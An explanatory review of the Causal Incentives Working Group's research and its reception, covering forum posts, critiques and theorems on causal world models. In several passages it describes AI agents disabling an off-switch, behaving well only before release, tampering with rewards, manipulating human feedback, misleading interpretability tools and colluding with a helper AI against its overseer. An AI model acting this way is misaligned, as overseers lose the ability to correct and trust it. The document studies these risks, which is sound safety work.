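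The group also took up the more tractable cases first. It solved the case of one decision, then several decisions by an agent with enough memory, and then part of the case where the agent can forget. Carey and Everitt likewise studied a single shutdown instruction because they thought solving this case was probably the key to more general forms of correction. Theorists commonly work in this order, whether or not they have a thesis to finish.

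The effect of supervision is harder to assess. By May 2024, slides for Richens and Everitt's ICLR paper listed thirteen members of the group, eleven of them at universities, so their supervisors could have had considerable influence. But Carey thanks his supervisor, Evans, for the freedom to work on all kinds of projects. A statement in the thesis also calls Everitt an "active supervisor" of the human control paper, so some of the supervision came from DeepMind.

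Evans co-authored only one of the thesis's three papers, the one on insoluble diagrams, which is also the only one Everitt did not co-author. It is the most purely mathematical of the three and, by Carey's account, the least closely tied to safety. The statistics department may therefore have drawn Carey towards proofs, but the paper also builds directly on Lee's earlier criterion, which could explain its mathematical focus instead.

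## What the forum posts explained and how readers responded

Besides companion posts for single papers, the group wrote two longer explanations for the Alignment Forum, a progress report in June 2021 and a sequence of five posts in 2023. Both present separate papers as parts of one project. Some readers doubted the project as a whole, while others asked technical questions or wrote their own explanations.

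### The progress report of 2021

In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues covered the group's five papers from that year. In one, Langlois and Everitt examined how a learning system reacts when people can interrupt it. Supervisors may want to override a dangerous action or stop an agent whose internal activity suggests it is planning one, and whether the agent resists depends on how it learns.

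Suppose a robot can walk down a corridor to a goal worth 10 points, but a supervisor stops it half the time. It can also press a button that disables the off-switch, but it loses 1 point for doing so. If it presses the button, it always gets 9 points, compared with an average of 5 if it doesn't. An algorithm called empirical SARSA learns from the actions that actually happened, including the interruptions, so it learns to press the button. Q-learning, a more common algorithm, estimates values as if the robot will always take the best available action next, so it values the corridor at 10 points and doesn't press the button.

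The progress report compares four kinds of algorithm:

| Algorithm | How it treats interruptions | Hides its policy | Disables the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation, such as evolutionary search | Takes all their effects into account | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Ignores their effect on the current action but not on later ones | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | Assumes that the agent will control its next action | No | No |
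| Q-learning | Assumes that the next action will be the best one | No | No |

Everitt and colleagues explain the differences with one diagram for each set of assumptions. Q-learning works as if no arrow ran from the interruption rule to the agent's actions, so it has no incentive to change that rule. Experiments in small simulated worlds gave the same results. In one, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before its release, and the black-box optimisers behaved well in the simulation but not after release.

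The report treats reward tampering in a similar way. An agent might rewrite the code that computes its reward, influence the people whose feedback trains a reward model, or manipulate the inputs from which the reward function infers the state of the world. Other researchers had proposed remedies without using causal theory, and Everitt and colleagues found that each remedy removes an arrow in the causal diagram that the unwanted incentive depends on.

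The remedies have different drawbacks. An agent that judges future outcomes by its present reward function gains nothing by tampering with later versions of that function. But it also has no incentive to learn a better one, and it may later abandon its own plans if the function changes. Another remedy treats the true reward function as a hidden fact that the agent cannot influence. The agent then has a reason to learn about the function, but must infer it from evidence.

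For games, the report uses the example of a shop that sets either a full or a half price and a customer who decides whether to buy. The customer might threaten to buy only at half price. If the product is worth the full price to them, they would lose by carrying out the threat, so the shop should ignore it. Game theorists usually draw such a game as a tree of moves. Because the customer doesn't know how much stock the shop has, an analyst can't use the tree to solve the customer's choice separately. In the group's diagram, no arrow runs from the stock to the customer's payoff, so an analyst can solve the customer's choice first and rule out the threat.

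The report has no proofs and almost no formulas, but it includes an agenda. Everitt and colleagues planned to study several decisions and several agents, the objection by Armstrong and Gorman, and side effects. They also wanted a clearer account of what makes a node a decision or a utility, which *Discovering Agents* provided 14 months later. As encouragement, they listed three uses of CIDs by other research groups, including an analysis of whether an unambitious agent would try to break out of its box.

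### Five posts on safe AGI

The Causal Incentives Working Group's 2023 sequence, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, is broader. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. The sequence grew out of a conference tutorial, and the group recommends it on its website as an accessible overview of its work.

Everitt, Hammond and colleagues begin their introduction by writing that many people consider artificial agents the main existential threat from AGI, because an agent can pursue many goals better if it gains influence over the world. A misaligned agent might also resist people's attempts to stop it, unlike an asteroid heading for Earth. The abstract of *Agent Incentives* presents criteria and definitions, with no mention of such threats.

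The introduction also covers human agency, which is mostly absent from the group's early theorems. Everitt and Hammond's team worry that recommendation systems make it harder for people to pursue long-term goals, and that society may lose control of its direction as it delegates more decisions. They suggest that helping people help themselves may be safer than satisfying their desires directly, because it may depend less on perfect alignment. They add that artificial agents might one day deserve moral consideration.

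They derive a research programme from these concerns. They ask what kinds of agent are possible, how agents come into being, how people lose agency, how an observer could measure agency, and which relationships between agents are harmful. Each of the group's papers answers a small part of one of these questions.

A difference in audience explains some of this. The conference tutorial was called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, with "AI" instead of "AGI". But Everitt also discussed AGI risk outside the forum, at least in a talk. At a university seminar in August 2022, he said that human-level AI might become humanity's "best friend or worst enemy" (Everitt, 2022).

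The post *Causality* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) explains the basic theory with the example of a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always becomes green when it is on, and 30% of the time when it is off, so the overall chance of green grass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Someone who sees green grass should raise their estimate that the sprinkler was on from 30% to 0.3/0.51, or about 59%. Painting the grass green, however, gives no information about the sprinkler, so the estimate should stay at 30%. The joint probabilities alone do not determine the right estimate after painting, because they fit a causal arrow in either direction between the sprinkler and the grass.

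The same garden, with an owner called Mr Jones, appears in the posts on agency and incentives. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight ways a system can be more or less of an agent. These include how many options it has, how much it influences, how quickly and how well it adapts, how consistently it pursues a goal and whether it tries to preserve itself. By this account, the Go program AlphaGo is more coherent than a person but has far fewer options.

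They then ask whether designers could build systems with only some of these properties. A satnav pursues a goal in some sense but does nothing to preserve itself, and they hope more capable systems could be similar. They also ask whether researchers can measure goal-directedness in language models. MacDermott, Fox and others presented a general measure in 2024, and a 2025 paper from the group evaluated language models. This research followed an agenda that had first appeared on the forum, but the same people wrote the post and the papers, so the forum may not have prompted the work.

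### What the posts simplify

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues replace the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment in which Mr Jones has two copies of his sprinkler decision. One influences the world only through the grass, and the other in every other way. If the first copy affects his utility, he has an instrumental control incentive on the grass. This test is close to the 2020 condition and easier to follow, but it omits the requirement that the condition hold for every optimal policy.

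The posts also state assumptions more briefly. *Discovering Agents* relies on five assumptions to prove that its algorithms find the correct diagram, including one about what experimenters can change. In their post, MacDermott, Fox and their co-authors say only that the criteria are necessary and sufficient if the agents are "ideal game-theoretic players" and one has the right variables and experiments. Readers need the paper to learn when the method would fail.

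The last post, *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, makes a more serious simplification. It considers systems that learn from human feedback and a proposed safeguard called scalable oversight, in which a helper AI examines the system's work and warns the human about errors or manipulation. Ward and colleagues conclude that the system still has an incentive to manipulate the human's preferences, because a directed path runs from the system's behaviour through those preferences to the feedback.

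The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. A path means the diagram allows an incentive, but whether the incentive exists depends on the functions in the SCIM. If the helper's warnings were so good that manipulation never changed the feedback, the incentive would be absent even with every arrow in place. Ward and colleagues write near the start of the post that the agent "may" have such an incentive, but they drop this qualification when they assess the safeguards.

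In discussing interpretability, Ward and colleagues consider a human who gives feedback after looking at a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They use the test from *Discovering Agents* to decide whether the internal activity counts as a decision. If the human rewarded different behaviour, training would produce different internal activity, but the way that activity produces behaviour would stay the same. They therefore label the internal activity as the decision, and the diagram then shows that the network could have an incentive to mislead the interpretability tool. A designer who labelled the behaviour as the decision would miss this possibility.

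They also worry that the helper and the system might cooperate against the human. Standard decision theory may recommend that the two compete, but an agent that reasons about its whole policy may see that its choice of policy affects the other's training. Both could then gain by cooperating, even if each cares only about the present step.

The last part of the post compares two ways to protect a user's preferences. An impact measure penalises a system for changing them, which may give the system a reason to discourage new interests. A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to change the preferences or to keep them fixed, but it does not prevent echo chambers that arise by accident.

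In the incentives post, Everitt and Fox's team acknowledge that a graph shows only whether an optimal agent may respond to something, not whether it will respond appropriately. They add that the single-agent test fails for actor-critic systems. Adding other agents can also invalidate simpler results. For example, someone who gains information may end up worse off if an adversary knows they have it and becomes more cautious.

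### The sixth post

The sequence was meant to continue. MacDermott, Fox and their co-authors promised a later post on why an agent that adapts must have a causal model. The post on reward hacking ends with an announcement of one on misgeneralisation, where a system learns the wrong goal even though its feedback was correct. The announced post would also cover how to infer an agent's subjective causal model, the model of the world it uses to make decisions.

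A reader eventually commented that there was no next post and asked where else to find the material. In 2024 Everitt apologised and replied that it had been "on the backburner for a little bit", and that the content would come largely from *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In January 2026 the sequence page still listed only five posts, although its description lists generalisation, fairness and corrigibility as topics to come.

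Conference papers covered much of the missing material. Richens and Everitt had published the theorem on adaptation at ICLR. Bellot and colleagues' 2025 ICML poster defines a subjective causal model as one that describes which policy the agent chooses in different scenarios. Readers who relied on the forum sequence would have found neither the theorem nor this definition. Everitt gave no reason for the delay, so there is no evidence that the group had decided to favour conferences.

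### Christiano's assessment

The most searching criticism came from Paul Christiano in 2021, when someone asked him in an online question session how valuable he found several theoretical approaches to AI safety. He warned that his answers were half-baked and that he did not know all the work well. He supported applying incentive analysis to deployed reinforcement learning systems and saw value in getting researchers in that field to think formally about such questions. But he had three doubts about how far the framework could replace or complement other safety work.

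He expected most systems people want to deploy to have problematic control incentives anyway, so a test for those incentives could not serve as a filter. Carey strongly agreed that nobody could remove all such incentives, and hoped only for results about particular variables, such as a shutdown button.

The group's later post on reward hacking partly supports Christiano's expectation. Ward and colleagues examine four kinds of safeguard: scalable oversight, interpretability, impact measures and path-specific objectives. Only path-specific objectives remove the instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences.

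Christiano therefore argued that if the incentives are going to be there, designers need to know exactly what they are and how an agent responds to them. He wasn't sure designers would still need a general framework once they knew this. He also noted in passing that the analysis sets aside inner alignment, the problem that training may give a system goals other than the objective in the diagram.

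Carey agreed that designers sometimes need to know more than whether a decision affects a variable. The group had privately discussed directional quantities, such as whether a particular decision causes a particular outcome. Direction matters in the case of a shutdown button, for example. A robot that repairs a broken button and one that cuts its wires both influence whether the button works, and both may do so to gain utility. The arrows in the causal diagram can be the same for both robots, though only the one that cuts the wires is dangerous. Two years later, the sequence still described the yes-or-no answer as a limitation and left a finer analysis to future work.

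His last concern was that the formalism misses important incentives, so nobody should use it as an assurance of safety. His example was a pair of agents, one that predicts the world and another that optimises those predictions.

Carey took this point to be about influence on variables that do not themselves lead to reward. The group was starting to study "side-effect incentives", a provisional name for what became impact incentives, and had not decided whether they were as dangerous as control incentives. Everitt instead replied that the example needed incentives for several agents. He conceded that there were many subtleties but was "pretty confident" that the group would find a good account. The 2023 post on incentives still lists the extension to several agents as future work.

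Christiano concluded that he was somewhat more excited about Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to prove guarantees about learning agents. Carey said he basically agreed with Christiano about the facts but interpreted them more favourably. He thought the way to settle the matter was to apply causal analysis and its alternatives to many safety problems and compare the results. This test is reasonable but slow, and Carey said the group had done little of that work in the previous year.

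### Technical questions

The progress report drew comments from specialists, including Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference. He pointed the group to two papers on policies that act along only some causal paths, and mentioned forthcoming work that puts a causal model inside every state of a decision process. The group replied that one of the papers looked relevant to work it was doing in a different context, and called this "the benefit of speaking the same language". Shpitser warned that this paper's methods depend on the other paper's methods unless the model is very simple.

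The group's paper on path-specific objectives appeared at AAAI the following year. Shpitser's suggestions may have helped with the paper, but the group was already interested in the subject and did not say what it was working on. When the group asked to see the new work, Shpitser linked to a preliminary version and noted that it did not yet include changes suggested by peer reviewers.

Kosoy asked whether every game in the group's framework has a subgame perfect equilibrium, because she could not find the answer in the paper. Such an equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy, either in the whole game or in any part that can be solved separately. The group answered that every game does have one if an agent can coordinate all its decisions using a shared random bit, but not necessarily if each decision has to use its own randomness.

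A small game shows the difference. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and cannot remember its first choice. A guesser, who sees neither choice, also names 0 or 1. The agent gets a point if its two choices match and the guesser named the other number. Otherwise the guesser gets the point.

If the agent picks 1 with probability p the first time and, independently, q the second, it picks two 1s with probability pq and two 0s with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). These cannot both be more than 1/4, so the guesser can always hold the agent to 1/4 or less. But the agent can always get at least 1/2 by picking, both times, the number that the guesser names less often. At least one player can therefore always gain by changing policy, so the game has no equilibrium. With a shared random bit, the agent can play two 0s half the time and two 1s the other half. If the guesser also names each number half the time,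 neither player can do better.

The group added that an equilibrium without shared randomness exists if all agents remember their past decisions and what they knew when making them, and that an earlier result by Koller and Milch needs only a weaker condition. Kosoy had identified a gap in the explanation that an author could fill with one paragraph. The group promised more in a journal paper, published in 2023 as *Reasoning about Causality in Games*.

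Commenting on the introduction to the 2023 sequence, a reader familiar with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory of utility wondered why goals and preferences received so little attention compared with intention. A co-author replied that goals and preferences matter a great deal but may not be inherently causal, and that utility functions would play a large part in later posts.

### Who chooses the variables

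The longest dispute in the comments on the introduction to causality was about the role of the observer. A reader argued that somebody has to decide how to divide the world into variables before anyone can talk about cause and effect. People mostly divide it in similar ways, but an AI system may not.

Everitt replied that the variables form a reference frame, and that each one needs well-defined ways to measure it and set it. Once these are in place, he argued, causality is objective, because everyone who performs the same intervention and measurement will find the same distribution of results.

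The reader answered with a story about a lawn that needs water only when a violet cube is on it. A sensor turns on the sprinkler when it detects such a cube. The owner puts out a cube, returns after a week and finds the grass dead. The cube was covered in a fine mixture of red and blue paint, which looked violet to the owner, but the sensor did not detect it as violet. The owner is part of the system they are trying to describe, so their way of seeing affects what happens.

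Everitt said the owner and the sensor had measured two different variables. He said people can in practice test the sensor or check that they use words in the same way, but that the problem might become serious with superintelligent systems. He added that the problem also affects natural language and every other formal language, and that the group mostly uses causality as a descriptive language, to talk precisely about AI systems. The reader accepted this but thought people should worry more about the problem in general.

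The two largely agreed by the end. Everitt's answer defends the theorems, which hold for whatever variables a modeller chooses, but it leaves that choice to the modeller. If an AI system's concept of "harm" differs from its designer's in the way the sensor's violet differs from the owner's, a correct proof about one concept does not apply to the other.

Readers of the 2019 paper on safety frameworks had earlier raised a similar problem. One pointed out that its diagrams divide up the proposals so differently that the proposals can be hard to compare. Everitt agreed that each diagram involves a modelling choice, but he thought the differences in this case came from the proposals themselves, because some specify a training procedure in detail and others specify only that the system somehow infers human preferences.

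The post on reward hacking led to an argument about the word "covert". Ward and colleagues describe manipulation as intentional and covert influence. A reader objected that nobody can objectively say which influence is covert, since anything might appeal to someone's biases. An author answered that a recommendation system may use covert methods without aiming to be covert, because its training doesn't discourage them and they are the easiest way to get more reward.

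The reader proposed defining manipulation using a Markov blanket, a boundary through which all influence between a system and its surroundings must pass. A bacterium lets some substances in through channels in its membrane, and a needle that pierces the membrane bypasses those channels. Manipulating a person would similarly mean bypassing their senses and judgement. The author thought this was possible but asked what the boundary adds. Manipulative and honest messages both enter through the eyes and ears, so someone would still have to define the boundary in a way that separates them. Both agreed on the informal idea of bypassing a person's reasoning, but the exchange did not produce a formal definition.

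### How the explanations spread

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, covered the progress report and had summarised some of the group's work before. Its summary presents CIDs as a formal theory of incentives, prompted by the worry that AI systems will have the wrong incentives, and names interruption, reward tampering and games as applications. It tells readers what the group was doing but doesn't explain how any of the criteria work.

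BlueDot Impact also included the progress report by Everitt and colleagues in a podcast of resources from its AI Safety Fundamentals courses. The 23-minute recording is dated 4 January 2025, three and a half years after the report came out. The report's inclusion shows that somebody still thought it worth learning from, but doesn't show whether many students listened to the recording or whether all of them had to.

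Links in overviews by alignment researchers may be another sign of influence. *Paradigms of AI alignment*, a forum overview from June 2022, links to the progress report. Victoria Krakovna, who wrote the overview, worked at DeepMind and had co-written the 2019 frameworks paper, so the link is weak evidence of interest outside the group and its collaborators.

Readers valued the explanations for different reasons. Reber wrote that the frameworks paper had given him "a lot of clarity" about AI safety concepts and was accessible without much training in causality. Another reader found CIDs interesting but not very useful, because a modeller has so much freedom in drawing them. But the same reader praised the paper's short descriptions of other people's safety proposals, and thought it explained one of Christiano's ideas more clearly than anything they had read by Christiano.

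### Readers explain a theorem

The group did not write a companion post for *Robust agents learn causal world models*, but in December 2024 a LessWrong user called Dalcy published an illustrated summary, followed by a detailed walkthrough of the proof. Dalcy wrote both during a fellowship in agent foundations, a field that studies what any capable agent must be like.

The proof works out what an agent has learned by finding the conditions under which its decision changes. Suppose an agent decides whether to take an umbrella, and gets 1 point if it takes one and it rains, or leaves it at home and it stays dry. An experimenter leaves the weather alone with probability q and otherwise makes it rain. The agent knows q but not whether the experimenter will intervene. If rain normally has probability r, the overall probability of rain is qr + (1 − q).

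When q is small, rain is nearly certain and the agent takes the umbrella. The agent switches when q rises enough to make rain and dry weather equally likely. If the switch comes at q = 0.625, then 0.625r + 0.375 = 0.5, so r, the natural chance of rain, is 0.2. The experimenter learns this by watching only the agent's choices. The full proof works backwards from the utility in this way, one variable at a time.

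Dalcy praised the result but criticised its setting. The theorem assumes that the agent learns of each intervention directly, whereas a real agent has to notice changes through its senses. Dalcy also thought the term "world model" was misleading, because the proof extracts a causal model from behaviour without showing that the agent uses one internally. Similarly, someone can calculate a utility function from a person's consistent bets without showing that the person has one in their head.

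Another reader had written the opposite, that robust agents "must internally represent" something equivalent to a causal model. Dalcy's reading fits the proof better, because every step uses only the agent's choices.

While explaining the proof, forum reader Dalcy also checked it as a reviewer would, after the conference had already accepted the paper. Dalcy listed three assumptions that the paper seemed to make without stating them about agents that are nearly but not perfectly optimal. These were that the agent's loss stays small in every situation it can observe, not just on average, that its choices remain deterministic, and that its switching points are slightly shifted versions of the ideal ones. A nearly optimal agent could in principle switch back and forth in a more complicated way. Dalcy added that the three assumptions might follow from the stated ones. If they do not, the theorem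 covers fewer imperfect agents than it appears to.

In June 2025, *Good Regulator Theorems*, a page that collects LessWrong posts on related results, listed Dalcy's summary with 57 points and two comments. It also listed a 2021 post by John Wentworth with 139 points and 39 comments, and another explanation of a theorem with 24 points and three comments.

Members of the group still felt that causality got too little attention. When two other writers argued in January 2022 that causality might matter for transformative AI, a commenter from the group agreed that it was under-represented in the safety field. Three years later Alexis Bellot, a co-author of the group's 2025 paper on predicting agents, made the same complaint in *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety*. He collected twelve reasons to study causality, including that it could help predict an AI system's actions in new environments,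 infer its beliefs and check its plans. A reader strongly agreed, and suggested that LessWrong's interest in unusual decision theories affects how people there discuss causality.

In April 2026, *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (2025) had 11 points. That fits Bellot's complaint, but scores are poor evidence of influence. They combine approval with visibility, and votes from established users count for more. They don't show how many people read a post or changed their research because of it. Kosoy's question and Dalcy's list of assumptions each came from a single reader, but they are better evidence of the quality of attention the posts received than any of these scores.

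## How academic researchers received the work

In 2024, ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave an honourable mention to *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In this paper, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can cope with enough changes in its environment must have learned how that environment works. Researchers outside the Causal Incentives Working Group have since extended this theorem and a related one from 2025, mostly to study causal discovery and capable agents rather than incentives.

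### What the theorem states

A distributional shift is a change in an environment that makes its data differ from the data an agent trained on. In their ICLR slides, Richens and Everitt use the example of a medical assistant trained on symptoms, treatments and diseases. Most people in the data take painkillers when they feel ill, but a new user takes them all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. An assistant that has learned only that painkillers go with illness may misdiagnose this user, while one that has learned why people take painkillers can allow for the difference.

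Richens and Everitt measure how well an agent copes by its regret, the expected utility it loses compared with an optimal policy. They describe the environment by a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its parents. Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift in a large set. An observer who knows its policy for each shift can then reconstruct an approximate network, with probabilities P′ that satisfy

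|P′(v | parents of V) − P(v | parents of V)| ≤ γ(δ).

The error bound γ is 0 when δ is 0 and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The observer recovers the exact graph and probabilities for every variable that affects utility if the agent is optimal, but may miss arrows that represent weak effects if the agent is only nearly optimal.

The shifts are mixtures of what the paper calls local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable. A local intervention might set a patient's temperature to 37 degrees, add one degree to it, or swap a variable's "yes" and "no" values. A mixture applies several such rules with given probabilities. An experimenter can make these changes without already knowing the causal graph, so the proof does not assume knowledge of the graph it recovers.

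Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low after a shift. The same model works for any other utility function that depends on the same variables. They suggest this could explain how narrow training produces general competence.

### How choices reveal causes

In the umbrella example, an experimenter learned the chance of rain from the point at which the agent's choice changed. The same method can reveal a causal arrow. Suppose air pressure is either high or low, and the experimenter wants to know whether it affects rain.

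The experimenter forces the pressure to be high and repeats the earlier test, in which q is the probability of leaving the weather alone. If the agent again switches at q = 0.625, the chance of rain at high pressure is 0.2. Next the experimenter forces the pressure to be low. The agent now takes the umbrella even when the experimenter leaves the weather alone, so the experimenter mixes in forced dry weather instead. If the agent switches at q = 0.714, the chance of rain at low pressure is 0.5/0.714, or 0.7.

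Forcing the pressure changed the chance of rain, so pressure affects rain. If rain affected pressure instead, forcing the pressure would not have changed the chance of rain.

Finally, the experimenter leaves the pressure alone and finds in the same way that the overall chance of rain is 0.4. If p is the probability of low pressure, then 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.4, so p is also 0.4, which completes the model.

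An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. If it can lose up to 0.04 points, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.6 and q = 0.65 at high pressure, and the experimenter's estimate of the chance of rain may be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.23. Doubling the permitted loss roughly doubles the range, to between 0.13 and 0.26. Richens and Everitt also tested their method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and showed that the method can recover the causal model from an agent's policy.

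The result is surprising because causal discovery usually requires measuring the responses of many variables to interventions. Under an earlier result, the causal hierarchy theorem, passive observation is almost never enough to predict the effects of all interventions. Richens and Everitt show that knowing how a single decision responds to interventions is almost always enough to do so. The University of Freiburg's *Questions for the seminar paper "Robust agents learn causal world models"* asks students to explain how the two theorems differ and what the paper's assumptions imply.

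### What it assumes

The observer has to know the agent's utility function and which variables make up the environment, including all common causes. There must also be no single policy that is optimal in every possible environment, since an agent with such a policy would not need to learn anything.

The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. Suppose one variable makes a price more volatile without changing its average. An agent that cares only about average profit acts the same regardless of volatility, so its choices reveal nothing about that variable. Such cases require an exact coincidence in the numbers, so they have zero probability when the environment is drawn from any smooth distribution.

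Robustness is a much stronger requirement, because the agent must do well after every mixture of local interventions on every variable, and also when it loses some of its inputs. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model.

The paper also assumes that the agent knows which shift has happened, which Dalcy criticised on LessWrong. The paper's partial answer is that the theorem also covers an agent that does well without this information, since that agent could ignore the information and still do well. The theorem does not cover an agent that performs badly until it notices the change.

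The last assumption, that the agent's decision doesn't influence anything in the environment that affects its utility, matters most for safety. Richens and Everitt call such tasks unmediated. Image classification is unmediated because the label doesn't change the image, but most control and reinforcement learning tasks are not. Instrumental control incentives require a path from the decision through the environment to utility, so the 2024 theorem leaves out the tasks in which they can arise. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to these tasks because the assumption mainly simplified the proofs.

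### Generalisation in the abstract, safety in the talk

In their abstract, Richens and Everitt present the theorem as an answer to an old question about intelligence. They mention its implications for areas "including transfer learning and causal inference", and do not mention safety. Transfer learning means applying what a system learned in one setting to another. The theorem limits how well this can work. If the training data can't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X, no method can guarantee good performance after every shift where the direction matters.

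Safety is one of seven topics in the full paper's discussion. Definitions of harm, deception, manipulation and incentives rely on causal models, and some researchers doubt that anyone can obtain those models in practice. Robin Evans, Carey's doctoral supervisor, co-wrote one of the papers that Richens and Everitt cite for this doubt. Richens and Everitt reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned the model, and that people can extract it. This answers the doubt only in principle, because their extraction method requires an agent that copes with every shift and an experimenter who can impose those shifts.

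In the discussion, Richens and Everitt also cite an Alignment Forum post in which John Wentworth points out that a theorem from 1970 is much weaker than its usual reading, that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. They offer their own theorem as a more precise, causal version.

Everitt's talk at ICLR on 7 May 2024 introduced the audience to a safety purpose that the abstract leaves out. On one of the first slides, Richens and Everitt introduce the group as "Working on AGI Safety and Alignment" and ask how to anticipate and reduce risks from powerful future AI. On the closing slides, they conjecture that robustness leads to general competence. They add that robust agents can understand harm and manipulation, and that people can reasonably ascribe intent to these agents.

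The group had been even more open in its tutorial on 31 July 2023 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI. Carey and colleagues quoted Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton on machines taking control, and gave the same warning about artificial agents as in the forum sequence. They covered fairness, manipulation, human control, agency, games and generalisation.

The tutorial also included an early version of the theorem, from a "forthcoming" paper, *Causal modeling is needed for robust generalisation*. Carey and colleagues used it to explain goal misgeneralisation. In a well-known experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of a level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. The training data were consistent with a reward for getting the coin and with a reward for reaching the end, so by the theorem no agent trained on that data could be guaranteed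 to generalise correctly.

The ICLR abstract may omit safety because its authors wanted the widest possible readership, or because the theorem is about generalisation. The abstract and slides don't show which explanation is right.

### Awards and other recognition

ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation and considered it for an award. Choi, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, report that their committee of eight narrowed 44 papers to about 20, then chose five winners and eleven honourable mentions. They praised Richens and Everitt for progress on the theory of how causal reasoning helps agents generalise, with "potential implications for a range of related fields". Their statement doesn't mention safety, and neither does the paper's abstract.

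The group's other honours had come in 2023. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, by James Fox, Matt MacDermott and four others, won the best paper award at TARK. STAI CDT, the British centre where MacDermott was a doctoral student, interviewed him for its news item *Matt MacDermott co-authors paper that wins Best Paper Award at TARK 2023* (2023). He said that theoretical safety researchers had used multi-agent influence diagrams, but that the theory underlying the diagrams was less developed than that of other game models. The paper added standard ideas from game theory that the diagrams lacked. He said the award had surprised the authors.

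NeurIPS chose *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, the group's paper on deception, as a spotlight that December. Ward, Toni and colleagues begin the abstract by calling deceptive agents a challenge for the safety of AI systems. An openly safety-related paper could therefore win recognition at a leading machine-learning conference, although this one also had graphical criteria and experiments in its favor.

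*Reasoning about Causality in Games* received a smaller honour when AAAI reprinted its abstract in the conference's journal track. According to upcarta, a website that collects recommendations, Judea Pearl called the paper "extremely interesting" on Twitter in April 2023. He recommended it to his followers to "mull over, while I do the same", so he had not yet formed a considered judgement.

### Agents that change their environment

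Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan, of Oregon State University, studied the case that Richens and Everitt had left open. In *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), they called the absence of mediation a strong assumption and gave exceptions such as a self-driving car, which affects the traffic around it, and a factory robot, which moves the objects it works with. A longer version followed at a workshop in May 2025. They then published *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) in the main track of NeurIPS.

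The workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), describes an algorithm called LearnCID, which reuses the ICLR paper's method for finding the point at which a choice changes. In one example, a decision affects B, B may affect A, and the agent gets a point if its decision matches A. The experimenter forces B to be 0, which cuts off the decision's influence on it, and uses the point at which the agent's choice changes to find that A is then 0 with probability 0.7. When B is forced to be 1, that probability is 0.1, and the difference shows that an arrow runs from B to A.

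Forcing a variable to a value sometimes loses the signal. In another example, an AI system controls a sprinkler. It knows the month but not whether it will rain, and its goal is to have wet grass without wasting water. Rain affects the system's utility only through the grass, which the sprinkler also wets. To learn how often it rains in each month, the experimenter has to let both rain and the sprinkler affect the grass.

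Ceriscioli and Mohan deal with this by assuming that the modeller already knows the direct effects of the decision, which in this example means knowing how the sprinkler and the rain together wet the grass. LearnCID then infers the rest. The modeller can therefore learn from a robust agent how its environment works, except for the immediate consequences of the agent's own actions, which are often what a safety researcher most wants to know.

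The workshop result also requires a perfectly optimal agent, whereas Richens and Everitt had allowed for some regret. Ceriscioli and Mohan said they were working on the approximate case. Their algorithm is slow because the number of switching points it may have to find grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ignoring constant factors, their formula gives about 100,000 switching points for ten two-valued variables and about 420 million for twenty.

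They extend the method to several agents by treating the policies of all but one as fixed parts of the environment. The experimenter can then learn enough from one robust agent to calculate the best policies for the others. This works if the other agents keep the same policies while the experimenter makes changes. Agents as *Discovering Agents* defines them might not, since they would adapt to the changes.

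For tasks with many steps, the algorithm compares two successive moments and assumes that the world works the same way throughout. On a farm, comparing two days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation has no effect on the soil, which is false in the dry season. Ceriscioli and Mohan propose adding time to the model or repeating the analysis for each period.

Ceriscioli and Mohan's work makes the theorem relevant to tasks where instrumental control incentives can arise, but they do not pursue this connection. They cite *Agent Incentives* for the definition of a CID and do not use its incentive concepts. Their introduction cites two surveys of AI safety problems to support the general aim of building reliable systems, and their first keyword is "causal discovery".

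### Follow-ups to the 2025 theorem

In *General agents contain world models*, the group used goals instead of shifts to work out what an agent knows. Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on 30% of tries, and an observer lets it choose between two goals. It can press a red button first, and succeed if the door opens at most k times in the next 50 tries, or press a blue button first, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The buttons do nothing else, so the robot's first press shows which outcome it thinks is more likely. As the observer raises k, a capable robot switches from blue to red at 15, so the observer estimates the door's chance of opening as 15/50, or 0.3.

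In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) restates the group's bound on the error. For an optimal robot and this door, the error is at most about 0.065 with 50 tries and 0.032 with 200. He then removes two of the original assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it can see the whole state of its environment.

An agent that randomises still reveals some of what it knows if it has to perform well. Suppose it must achieve at least 90% of the best possible success rate, and one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. It then has to choose the better option with probability at least 0.87. It can choose freely only when the options are almost equally good, so the observer can find the switching point, though less precisely, provided the agent achieves more than half of the best possible success rate.

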